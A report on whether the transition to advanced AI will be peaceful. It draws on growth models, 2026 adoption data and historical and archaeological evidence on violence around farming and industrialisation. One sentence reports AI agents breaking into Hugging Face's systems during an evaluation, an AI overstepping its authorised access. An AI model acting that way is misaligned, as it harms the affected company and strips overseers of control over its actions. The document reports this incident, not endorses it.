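# Will the transition to advanced AI be peaceful? What earlier technological revolutions show

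## What is being compared, and what would count as a peaceful transition?

A technological transition is the spread of a new way of producing, communicating or fighting through a society. The usual examples are the change from foraging to farming, which began around ten thousand years ago, the arrival of the printing press in fifteenth-century Europe, and the industrial revolution, which began in Britain in the middle of the eighteenth century. Many people now add artificial intelligence (AI) to the list. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) quotes Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who called AI "more profound than fire or electricity". The economic historian Carlota Perez ranks AI lower, treating it as part of the computing revolution that began half a century ago, in an article that Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes.

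People draw hope or alarm from these comparisons, and hope is easier when the history is described vaguely. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that history contains no true rupture, because every disruptive shift eventually became governable. His examples include the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops, animals and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. In his account, it produced massive demographic change, which the states and markets of the time absorbed. Much of that change was the death of most of the people already living in the Americas, many from smallpox and many at the hands of conquerors. So a shift can end in stable government and still have gone horribly. A fair comparison needs a threshold for how big a change must be to include, and a definition of "peaceful" that accounts for the people who didn't survive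 the transition.

### From revolutions in science to revolutions in the economy

A paradigm shift is the replacement of one framework of thought or practice by another. The idea comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist who became a historian of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he thought that a mature science alternates between normal and revolutionary phases. In the normal phase, the scientists of a field share a paradigm, which consists of theories, instruments, values and, above all, model solutions to problems, such as Newton's *Principia* or Ptolemy's calculations of the positions of the planets. They solve puzzles within this framework rather than testing it, much as someone does a crossword in the belief that it has an answer. They ignore or explain away results that don't fit, which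 Kuhn called anomalies, for as long as they can. When the anomalies become too troublesome, scientists lose confidence in the framework, and this crisis becomes a revolution if they adopt a rival one.

Kuhn thought that science makes progress through such revolutions, but that a later theory may be unable to explain something the earlier one explained. Philosophers call this Kuhn-loss. He also held that no neutral rule decides between rival paradigms. He called them "incommensurable", meaning that they share no common measure, so reasonable scientists can disagree about whether to switch.

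The Italian economist Giovanni Dosi (1982) applied the idea to technology in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*. He traced technical progress to the interaction of technical and economic forces, and rejected as one-sided the earlier explanations that relied on either buyers' demand or scientific advances. A technological paradigm, in this sense, is the tacit agreement among engineers and firms about where to look for improvements and what counts as one. Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, gives the example of cars and aeroplanes, which everyone in the 1950s and 1960s expected to keep getting bigger, whereas everyone expects microprocessors to get smaller.

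Such knowledge is hard to pass on. Cimoli and Dosi (1995) argue in *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* that a backward firm doesn't adopt the best technique in its industry because it doesn't know how, even with the blueprints. They bet that if cooks from several countries were given identical recipes, most eaters would still rank the English dinners below the French ones. People whose living depends on an older technique face the same difficulty, as a hand-loom weaver couldn't become a mill engineer by reading the manual.

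Christopher Freeman, a British economist, worked on a larger scale, studying how inventions cluster into systems. Television, for example, gave rise to makers of sets, broadcasting equipment and a new kind of advertising. His *Technical Innovation, Organisational Innovation, Changes of Techno-Economic Paradigm and Evolutionary Economics* related technical change to changes in institutions and to long cycles in economic development. Perez, who wrote with him, defined a technological revolution as a cluster of these systems that can transform the rest of the economy. It does so through what she calls a techno-economic paradigm, a name she chose to connect with Dosi's. This is the body of practice that firms and consumers come to accept as common sense about which inputs are cheap, how to organise a factory and what is worth investing in.

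Perez counts five such revolutions and dates each from a single event: Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford (1771), the trial of the *Rocket* steam locomotive (1829), Andrew Carnegie's steel plant in Pittsburgh (1875), Henry Ford's first Model T (1908) and Intel's microprocessor (1971).

The parallel with Kuhn weakens because people lose much more in Perez's revolutions than an astronomer who clung to Ptolemy, who lost only an argument. Skills become obsolete, new industries replace the leading ones, incomes diverge, and public institutions typically lag private firms by twenty to thirty years. She regards this turbulence as a regular feature of all five revolutions. That doesn't mean all five were violent, and if only some were, upheaval alone can't explain the violence.

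Other scholars count differently. Perez and Murray Leach (2022), in *Technological Revolutions*, surveyed the rival schools and found no agreement on how to define technological revolutions or how many there have been. They see each chronology as a theory built around its own question, and think none can be called simply correct. Perez herself gave up the older scheme of "long waves" of growth and decline, after she and Freeman had changed its dates in 1988.

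The choice of dates determines which wars fall inside a transition. The First World War began six years into Perez's age of the automobile. But in a table that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compiled from several scholars' work, one transformation ends in 1900 and the next begins in 1930, so the war falls between them. Someone arguing that new technology brings war, or that it doesn't, therefore has some room to choose dates that support their case.

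### How large a change

Each of these revolutions depended on at least one general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam, electricity and the computer are standard examples. The productivity gains often arrive late because a new source of power or information needs many complementary inventions first.

Nuclear weapons don't qualify, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note, even though these weapons permanently changed relations between the great powers. Ranking technologies by their economic effects can therefore understate the importance of those that matter enormously for war but barely affect the rest of the economy.

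The term "transformative AI" refers to something larger than most general-purpose technologies. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, roughly, as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He conceded that this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, under which AI would count if it met at least one of these conditions:

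- It could do, without human help, everything that scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- It could do, at roughly the cost of hiring people, the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It took the form of surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI technology that itself drove such a transition.

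None of this requires a machine that has a humanlike mind or is good at everything. The term is therefore broader than "artificial general intelligence", a machine that could perform any intellectual task a person can, and broader still than "superintelligence", a machine that greatly exceeds people in nearly every domain. The last condition matters especially for peace because it covers AI that transforms the world through force without first transforming work.

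Karnofsky had in mind a larger change than readers often assume. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any other on the chart, including the Black Death and both world wars. The chart is useful for judging the size of a change, but it is a poor measure of bloodshed, since two wars that killed tens of millions of people look small on it.

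Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought the existing definitions were too loose and proposed three levels. At every level, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change a single domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI would change most important parts of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would also shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as farming and industry did.

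Confusingly, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's top level is close to what Karnofsky calls simply "transformative". This report uses Karnofsky's sense, because the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions is what is in dispute. But the bottom level could matter more for peace. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think it plausible that swarms of armed drones could change warfare irreversibly without any further advance in AI, in which case the danger might come well before the economic transformation.

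### What would count as peaceful

A transition to a new technology is peaceful if it does not cause large-scale killing, armed revolt, violent repression or war. The definition includes repression because a government can prevent unrest over a hated machine by using soldiers and executions. "Large-scale" is vague. If a crowd burns one mill and a guard shoots one rioter, that is a tragedy, but few people would put it in the same class as a civil war.

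The violence can be between workers or citizens on one side and owners or the state on the other. Historians measure it by the machines broken and buildings burned, the number of people killed, and the arrests, executions and troop deployments ordered in response. The official response partly reflects how afraid the government was, since a nervous government may send thousands of soldiers against a few hundred men with hammers when a more confident one may send none.

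It can also run between groups with different religious or political beliefs, including when a ruling group persecutes the rest. The evidence is how many people died in massacres and civil wars, were executed for heresy or dissent, or fled. Court-ordered executions were better documented than mob killings, so a historian who relies on execution records will miss many deaths.

Finally, states can fight each other. The usual measures are the number of wars begun and the number of deaths in battle, and by a common convention a conflict becomes a war once about a thousand people have died in the fighting. The two measures can move in opposite directions. A new weapon might make wars rarer and each war far deadlier, and then the verdict depends on which count one prefers. (Population matters too: ten thousand deaths were a much larger share of humanity in 1500 than they are now.)

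Harm is separate from violence. Falling wages, hunger, epidemics and dangerous work can ruin or end more lives than any riot, so a transition can be peaceful in this sense and still be cruel to the people who live through it. Some peace researchers reject the distinction and speak of "structural violence" when a society lets people die of avoidable poverty. This seems fair as a moral complaint, but if hardship already counts as violence, nobody can find out whether hardship leads people to fight, which is one of the main questions. In the Columbian Exchange, the spread of smallpox was mostly harm and the conquest was violence. An account of a transition should include both but count them separately.

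### Reasons, means and coincidences

The hardest part of the definition is "as a result of the change", because a new technology can be related to a fight in three ways.

A new technology may give people a reason to fight that they would not otherwise have had. In 1811 stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire began to smash knitting frames because employers were using them to make cheap goods and hold down pay.

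A new technology may give people the means to fight. Perez lists tanks alongside tractors among the products of the internal combustion engine. The British army first sent tanks into battle in 1916, two years into the First World War, so they can't have caused it, although they changed how armies fought it. More generally, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot the world's capacity to make war, though not how people used it, over four thousand years. That capacity climbs steeply with the industrial revolution, as does income.

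A technology can also coincide with a conflict that has other causes. Intel announced its microprocessor in November 1971, and India and Pakistan went to war that December over the future of what is now Bangladesh, but no one attributes the war to the microprocessor.

Most cases are harder than that one. Printing spread through Europe in the decades before the religious wars of the sixteenth century. It may have helped cause the wars, been a tool for the people involved, or both, or it may have played no part. Researchers can't rerun the century without the press, so they look for substitutes for that experiment.

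A natural experiment is a study that uses an accident of history or geography to separate cause from correlation. Suppose a hill blocks a radio signal to one village but not to its neighbour. If the villages are otherwise alike, the radio probably caused any difference in violence between them.

Researchers can estimate the effect of a suspected cause by using an instrumental variable, which is a factor that affects the outcome only through that cause. For example, early cotton mills needed fast streams, so researchers could estimate the mills' effect on rioting by comparing parishes with fast and slow streams. The method fails if stream speed was linked to rioting in some other way, perhaps because hilly parishes, where streams run faster, were also poorer.

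A commitment problem occurs when a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger. For example, mill owners might offer pensions to workers who accept the machines. But the workers will lose the power to strike once the machines are running, so they have good reason to doubt the offer and to fight while they still can. Political scientists have used the same reasoning in a formal model of why a state might attack a rival that is catching up with it.

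## How does AI compare with earlier technologies in size and speed?

How fast a technology appears to have spread depends on the starting date. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but mines had used Thomas Newcomen's cruder engine since 1712. For AI, the starting point could be the mathematics of neural networks in the 1940s, or ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. The table below counts from the version of each technology that spread widely. This makes AI's spread look faster, because it leaves out about seventy years of research.

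The figures for farming come from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000), in which the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to two million years of estimated world output. Those for steam and for computing's effect on productivity come from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), and most of those for electricity come from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the uptake of AI and personal computers in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

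| Technology | Clock starts | Time to wide use | Time until productivity visibly rose | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | about 8000 BC | about 3,000 years to become the main source of growth | output per person hardly rose, because extra food fed extra people | world output doubled every 909 years instead of every 224,000 |
| Printing | 1450s | decades | no visible rise in estimates of world output | too small for a growth period of its own in Hanson's curves |
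| Steam | 1769 | about 60 years to match water power in Britain | about 80 years | 0.38 percentage points a year at its British peak, 1850–70 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 37 years to drive just over half of US factory machinery | about 40 years | productivity growth in US manufacturing went from under 1% to over 5% a year in the 1920s |
| Computing | 1971 | 20% of US adults had a PC within three years of the first mass-market model | about 25 years | 0.68 points a year in the US in 1974–90, about 1.8 in 1996–2001 |
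| AI | 2022 | 40% of US adults had used generative AI within two years | not yet clear | unknown |

The columns aren't perfectly comparable, since trying a free chatbot is a much smaller commitment than buying a computer in 1984, but the gaps between the rows are too large for measurement differences to explain. Farming took longer to spread than all the later technologies combined, and computing produced benefits faster than steam did.

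### A sequence of growth modes

Hanson described history as a sequence of growth modes, periods in which the world economy doubled at regular intervals. He estimated that output doubled every 224,000 years while people hunted and gathered, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Farming and industry each brought growth more than a hundred times faster than the mode before.

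Hanson also had to model how one mode of growth gives way to the next. The simplest way is to add the old and new economies together, as if they grew side by side. He preferred to combine two modes, x and y, as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), which is ordinary addition when a is 1. A large a makes the switch abrupt, because the bigger economy soon dominates the total, and an a just above 0 makes it gradual. He estimated a at 2.4 for the transition to farming, which competed with hunting for the same land and labour, and at 0.094 for the transition to industry, which grew up alongside farming and drew on the workers that better farming freed.

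Farming economies grew about 246 times faster than hunting economies, and industrial economies grew about 144 times faster than farming ones. If the next jump is of similar size, the economy's doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year. Hanson called such results fantastic, but pointed out that a forecast of industrial growth would have seemed just as fantastic to a farmer. He suggested computers that replace most human labour as one possible cause of such a jump.

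Hanson's argument rests on two jumps, or three if, like him, we count the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. His own alternatives show how weak this evidence is. A formula that simply adds the modes together, using four modes instead of three, fits the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%), but it puts the next doubling time anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years. The longest of these times is about 160 times the shortest from his preferred formula. In 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* gave a range of one month to four years, and by December 2000 Hanson wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode.

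Hanson's predicted dates have held up worse. If each growth mode lasted for as many doublings as earlier ones, the next should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. His preferred formula also has the industrial mode overtaking the farming one in 2020. Growth should then be midway between the two modes' rates, with output doubling roughly every twelve or thirteen years. World output took nineteen years to double, from 2000 to 2019, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020).

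Roodman assumed that growth speeds up smoothly as the economy gets bigger, rather than in separate modes, because more people have more ideas and everyone can copy them. In his model, leaving aside depreciation and random shocks, the growth rate is s·yᴮ, where y is world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, growth is steady. He estimated 0.55, so an economy of twice the size grows about one and a half times as fast, and each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, so output in the model reaches infinity, with a median estimate of 2047 for the year.

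Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He takes the result as a hint that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could shoot upwards, perhaps because of AI, or collapse. There is reason to be cautious about such projections, because in 1960 three scientists fitted the same kind of curve to population and got an infinite number of people on Friday 13 November 2026.

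Both approaches depend on how fast the ancient world grew, which is poorly known. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced one widely used set of population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found little evidence of steady acceleration before the industrial revolution and thought a one-off jump fitted the data at least as well. Roodman replied under Garfinkel's post that Garfinkel had tested whether B equals 1, although any B above 0 is enough to produce an explosion. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth* on his blog Cold Takes, called the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

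More recent research suggests that steady growth may not be exponential at all. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages. A country that adds 2 points a year grows at 2% when its productivity level is 100 and at 1% when it is 200. The yearly amount has jumped only rarely, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that professional forecasts also fit the additive pattern. If this is right, growth between jumps compounds less than either Hanson or Roodman assumed.

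So the growth record is good evidence that the world economy can speed up enormously, but it is little help in predicting when growth will speed up again or by how much.

### Why steam and electricity took so long

Crafts estimated how much steam added to British productivity growth using growth accounting, which splits the rise in output per worker into the part due to more equipment and the part due to better equipment. Between 1800 and 1830, the years of the great cotton mills, steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year. It added 0.20 points a year from 1830 to 1850 and 0.38 from 1850 to 1870. In the published version of the paper, Crafts put the peak of steam's contribution about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

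Early steam engines were expensive for the work they did. A job that needed 30 pounds of coal before Watt needed 12.5 with his engine, 5 with a high-pressure engine in the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth. High pressure needed stronger boilers, which textile mills could not use economically until the 1840s. Running one horsepower of steam for a year in a Lancashire mill cost £20.4 in both 1800 and 1830, so an owner with good water power had no reason to switch. In 1830 steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital. Even in 1870 mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

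Electric motors worked well much sooner, but factories were not laid out for them. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors often used them to turn sections of the old shaft (group drive), which saved little. The large gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Owners could then remove the shafts, use light single-storey buildings, and arrange machines in the order of the work. But few owners would scrap a serviceable factory for these benefits.

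Steam engines still provided around 80% of the power used to drive machinery in American factories at the turn of the century, according to Devine (1983). Electricity provided just over half by 1919 and nearly 80% by 1929. David and Wright credit the productivity surge of the 1920s partly to cheaper power from regional utilities and a boom in new plants. They also credit a change in the labour market unrelated to electric motors. The First World War and then new laws cut off mass immigration from Europe, wages rose by half or more, and firms took more care over whom they hired and kept. Productivity growth picked up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

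David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used this history to explain why computers seemed to do so little for productivity in the 1970s and 1980s. A later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and The Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, defends the parallel. Economists had blamed the disappointing figures on bad measurement, inflated hopes or the time firms need to learn and reorganise, and the paper argues that a general-purpose technology tends to produce all three at once. Crafts thought computers had raised productivity remarkably quickly compared with steam, and wondered why anyone had expected more.

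National productivity is a poor warning sign of unrest, however, because a change that economists can barely detect in the national figures can still ruin a particular trade. Nottinghamshire knitters smashed their frames in 1811, when steam was adding next to nothing to the British economy.

### What AI has done so far

People took up generative AI quickly but at first used it little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss. Firms have moved more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) cites Census survey data in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were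 scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

AI's capabilities have changed much faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That success rate is low for anyone who has to rely on the work. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the task length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a doubling every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May, it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

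The most dramatic numbers are for AI that helps to build AI, and the labs report these themselves. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate both shares. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern" capable of well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

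Outside checks are few, and their results are less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

There is even less evidence on productivity. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, called AI's contribution modest so far, though he expects it to come sooner than that of steam or electricity. A 2026 study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, reported by MIT Sloan in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. This looks rather like group drive, in which factories installed electric motors but kept the old shafts that drove their machines.

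### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI to unfold over decades. They call AI a "normal technology", but they put electricity and the internet in the same category, so they don't mean that it will be unimportant. They distinguish three stages, each with its own limit on speed: inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and the slow process of getting people and organisations to change how they work.

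Some of the limits come from the harm mistakes can do. A program taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because developers may not crash thousands of real cars to train them. Hospitals also have reason to adopt AI slowly. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so developers can't simply train a model on it. For the same reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor distrust exam scores. They argue that passing the bar exam shows a model can recall the law, which is only a small part of a lawyer's job.

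ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, goes further in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* and doubts that AI will match the effect of electricity alone. That doubt is reasonable, given how much electricity changed. ITIF also traces AI's core ideas back through ninety years of computing and expects ordinary rules to be enough to manage the risks. The age of the ideas is much weaker evidence that AI's effect will be modest. Michael Faraday demonstrated how to generate a current in 1831, half a century before Edison opened a power station, and electrification still transformed the factory.

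Makrehchi expects continuity in the typical case, with a small chance of something extreme. His tests for which is happening include whether AI systems materially improve themselves without human oversight, and whether schools, courts and labour markets can adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. On the laboratories' figures, AI has come much closer to meeting the first test in 2026 but has not met it, since people still supervise the work and choose its direction. Adoption by firms is rising slowly, which gives little sign that institutions are being overwhelmed.

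Many leaders of AI laboratories expect a far faster change. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". The Decoder reported in May that his co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These people sell AI and benefit from seeming close to a major advance. But Amodei was asking the industry to coordinate on a slower pace, which makes a sales motive less likely in his case.

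The evidence of 2026 supports the laboratories' view of what AI can do and Narayanan and Kapoor's view of what the economy has done with it. These findings are compatible, because the history of the dynamo suggests that use will lag behind ability. The main disagreement is over how long the lag will last. Factories waited forty years for the benefits of electricity because people had to work out new buildings, routines and kinds of training. If AI can do much of this work itself, that delay is a poor guide to how long AI will take. But if the delay comes mainly from regulators, habits and the need for real-world testing, better AI will shorten it only a little. Nordhaus, whose work Kishtainy describes, tested for an economic singularity and found most of the conditions far from met, partly because so much of the economy is physical.

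Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weakest where they argue that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, and that the speed of laboratory progress therefore matters little for its effects. AI can do harm without customers adopting it first. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as METR reported in August.

Speed matters for peace because it determines how much time people and institutions have to adjust. Steam power took about sixty years to catch up with water power, long enough for children to leave their parents' dying trade. A change of the same size within ten years would hit people in the middle of their careers. It would also happen before governments could adapt, if public institutions still lag private firms by the twenty to thirty years that Perez found. But slow change can still cause hardship. Kishtainy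 recounts that real wages in Britain stagnated through the early decades of industrialisation and only began to keep pace with productivity after the mid-nineteenth century.

AI will also be adopted faster for some uses than for others, and the limits on its speed may be weakest for military uses. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these limits are strongest in fields such as medicine, where regulators can keep an unsafe product off the market. They also cite the European Union's AI Act, but it exempts systems built solely for military use.

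## Did the change to farming and the change to industry make the world more violent?

Transformative AI is AI that would change the world as much as farming or industry did. The evidence of violence around those two earlier changes is very different. Historians can count the wars and deaths of the industrial age, but people took up farming thousands of years before writing, so archaeologists have to estimate violence from broken skulls.

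### Broken skulls

Skulls are useful evidence of violence because attackers often aim for the head, and a dent above the line of a hat brim is more likely to come from a blow than a fall. If the bone has started to heal, the victim survived; otherwise, the blow probably killed them. Counts based on skeletons miss many victims, since wounds that damage only soft tissue leave no trace. In the nineteenth century, only about a third of arrow wounds hit bone.

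*Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* (Fibiger, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) combines data on 2,363 people from six regions. The share with head injuries ranged from 7.4% in France to 16.9% in Denmark. It averaged 10.9% across the regions, and 3.2% had wounds that hadn't healed.

The figures for the hunter-gatherers who came before them are much less reliable. One survey listed 46 head injuries that looked like the result of assaults. Another scholar later estimated that the survey covered about 2,000 people, which gives a rate of 2.3%. But many of those skeletons had no intact skull, so the true rate must be higher. Fibiger and colleagues still think violence rose with farming, because injuries are much more common even among British farmers, whose bones are in similarly poor condition, than among the hunter-gatherers.

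On the Swedish island of Gotland, however, people who lived largely by hunting and fishing after about 3200 BC had head injuries almost as often as the farmers did, although only one of the 116 adults studied had a fatal one. Farmers already lived in the region, so these hunter-gatherers are an imperfect guide to life before farming.

Old records can also be badly wrong. *Large-scale violence in Late Neolithic Western Europe based on expanded skeletal evidence* reports a re-examination of a burial site in northern Spain that found 77 injuries earlier examiners had missed. The earlier work had put fatal head wounds at 0.5%. In the new count, which includes wounds to the rest of the body, 10.1% of the dead had unhealed injuries, and nearly all of those were men and boys.

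| Group | People examined | Injured | With unhealed injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| European hunter-gatherers before farming | about 2,000 (a guess) | about 2.3% (head) | unknown |
| Early farmers, north-western Europe | 2,363 | 10.9% (head) | 3.2% |
| Gotland hunter-gatherers, after 3200 BC | 116 | 10.4% (head) | 0.9% |
| Spanish burial site, about 3380–3000 BC | 338 | 23.1% (whole body) | 10.1% |

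The best evidence of a new kind of violence comes from mass graves. People of central Europe's first farming culture, which lasted from about 5600 to 4900 BC, seem to have wiped out whole villages towards the end of that period. Young women are scarce in three of the graves, probably because the attackers took them captive. At Halberstadt in Germany, according to *Early Neolithic executions indicated by clustered cranial trauma in the mass grave*, the dead were almost all men from elsewhere, and their killers had struck them on the back of the head. Yet archaeologists know of no such massacres for most of the time this culture existed, so the killing seems to have begun centuries after farming did.

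The delay was far longer in the Middle East, where people first took up farming. Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023), in *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, studied 3,539 skeletons and found head injuries or weapon wounds in 9.1%. The rate was almost the same among the region's last hunter-gatherers and its first farmers. It peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BC, when the first towns and rudimentary states appeared, fell during the Early and Middle Bronze Ages, and had risen again by the Iron Age. The similarity between hunter-gatherers and early farmers is less certain than the later peak, because the early sample includes few hunter-gatherers and over 90% of it comes from Turkey.

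### Land, stores and larger families

Farming gave people more to fight over. Foragers could usually walk away from a quarrel, but farmers who left would lose their cleared fields, animals and stored grain. Parents could also pass this wealth on, so gaps between families could widen with each generation. Fibiger and colleagues suggest that rich men took several wives and left other men with none, which would give the unmarried men a reason to go raiding. One English tomb held five generations of a family descended from one man and four women.

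Farming also made larger attacks possible. Farmers had more children and lived in bigger groups, and a village with a surplus could feed a raiding party. Farmers didn't need new weapons, since the axes and adzes they worked with could split a skull.

These pressures existed long before the worst violence, so they can't be the whole explanation. Baten and colleagues suggest that early farmers in the Middle East were still spread thinly enough to avoid each other. Later, people crowded into towns under governments too weak to settle their disputes. The Bronze Age kingdoms that followed had courts, written laws and more trade, and injuries became rarer even as inequality grew. Inequality alone is therefore a poor explanation, at least in this region. The timing is consistent with stronger states causing the decline, but Baten and colleagues don't claim to have proved that they did.

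Those states may have moved some of the violence elsewhere, making their own subjects safer but their neighbours less safe. Injuries appeared on 6.3% of the skeletons from Mesopotamia, compared with 18.6% of those from Iran, and Mesopotamian kings boasted in inscriptions of campaigns along their eastern borders.

### The potato and peace

More food doesn't always lead to more fighting. Potatoes came to Europe from South America in the sixteenth century, and farmers began to grow them widely around 1700. An acre of potatoes feeds many more people than an acre of wheat. Iyigun, Mueller and colleagues (2019) used the spread of potatoes as a natural experiment in *The Long-Run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400–1900*.

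They divided Europe, North Africa and the Near East into 274 squares, each 400 kilometres wide, and counted the battles in each square for every half-century. They then compared squares well suited to potatoes with less suitable ones, before and after 1700. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of fixed differences between squares and of changes that affected all squares equally. They measured suitability by soil and climate instead of actual harvests because war affected what people planted. Frederick the Great of Prussia, for example, learned the value of potatoes by seeing them keep peasants alive during an invasion.

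After 1700, a square whose suitability was one standard deviation higher had 1.74 fewer battles every fifty years than it would otherwise have had. That is 0.26 standard deviations of the number of battles. It is a big effect, given that the average square had only 1.79 battles in fifty years, although that average hides some squares with none and one with 105. (A battle that ran into a second calendar year counted twice.)

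The potato seems to have prevented wars from starting, but it had no clear effect on how long they lasted. The 2017 draft, *The Long-run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400-1900*, traced the result mainly to fewer civil conflicts. The most likely explanation is that people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so larger harvests lower food prices sharply and make farmland less worth fighting for. Wages also rise, which makes soldiering less attractive. The effect could have gone the other way, since cheap food can also feed an army.

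The study holds up well to several checks. The more suitable squares weren't already becoming more peaceful before 1700, and leaving out any of the largest wars makes little difference. The main difficulty is that land good for potatoes is usually good for wheat too (correlation 0.96). Iyigun and colleagues adjust for this, but when they also adjust for maize and other crops from the Americas, the effect shrinks by more than a quarter, and chance alone would produce one that size about one time in ten. I think this is decent evidence that more food can reduce fighting, but weaker evidence of how much.

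The potato reduced fighting in some parts of Europe relative to others, but the total number of battles kept rising.

### Fewer wars, larger armies

The table uses the same data to show how the number and size of wars changed over these centuries. It covers Europe, North Africa and the Near East, and includes civil wars and peasant revolts but not colonial wars or fighting at sea.

| Century | Wars | Battles | Battles per war |
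|---|---|---|---|
| 15th | 265 | 323 | 1.2 |
| 16th | 209 | 436 | 2.1 |
| 17th | 175 | 468 | 2.7 |
| 18th | 91 | 556 | 6.1 |
| 19th | 164 | 694 | 4.2 |

Better records probably explain part of the rise in battles, but wars were already becoming rarer and larger long before there were many factories, and they became more common again as industry spread. The number of wars roughly doubles from 146 in the eighteenth century to 299 in the nineteenth when colonial and naval wars are included, so some of Europe's apparent calm comes from counting only the fighting near home.

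Industry had a clearer effect on how many people a war could kill. Earlier armies usually stopped fighting in winter and struggled to feed themselves. Railways could carry food, shells and fresh troops to the front all year round. Factories could arm millions of men, and richer states could tax and borrow enough to pay for them. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), who studied the size of armies in thirteen powers between 1600 and 2000, attribute much of the rise of mass armies to the railway. By the usual count, 16.6 million people died in battle in the Second World War.

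Mass death didn't require industrialisation, however. China had barely begun to industrialise when the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64 killed around twenty million people, possibly more, many of them through hunger and disease.

### Has war declined?

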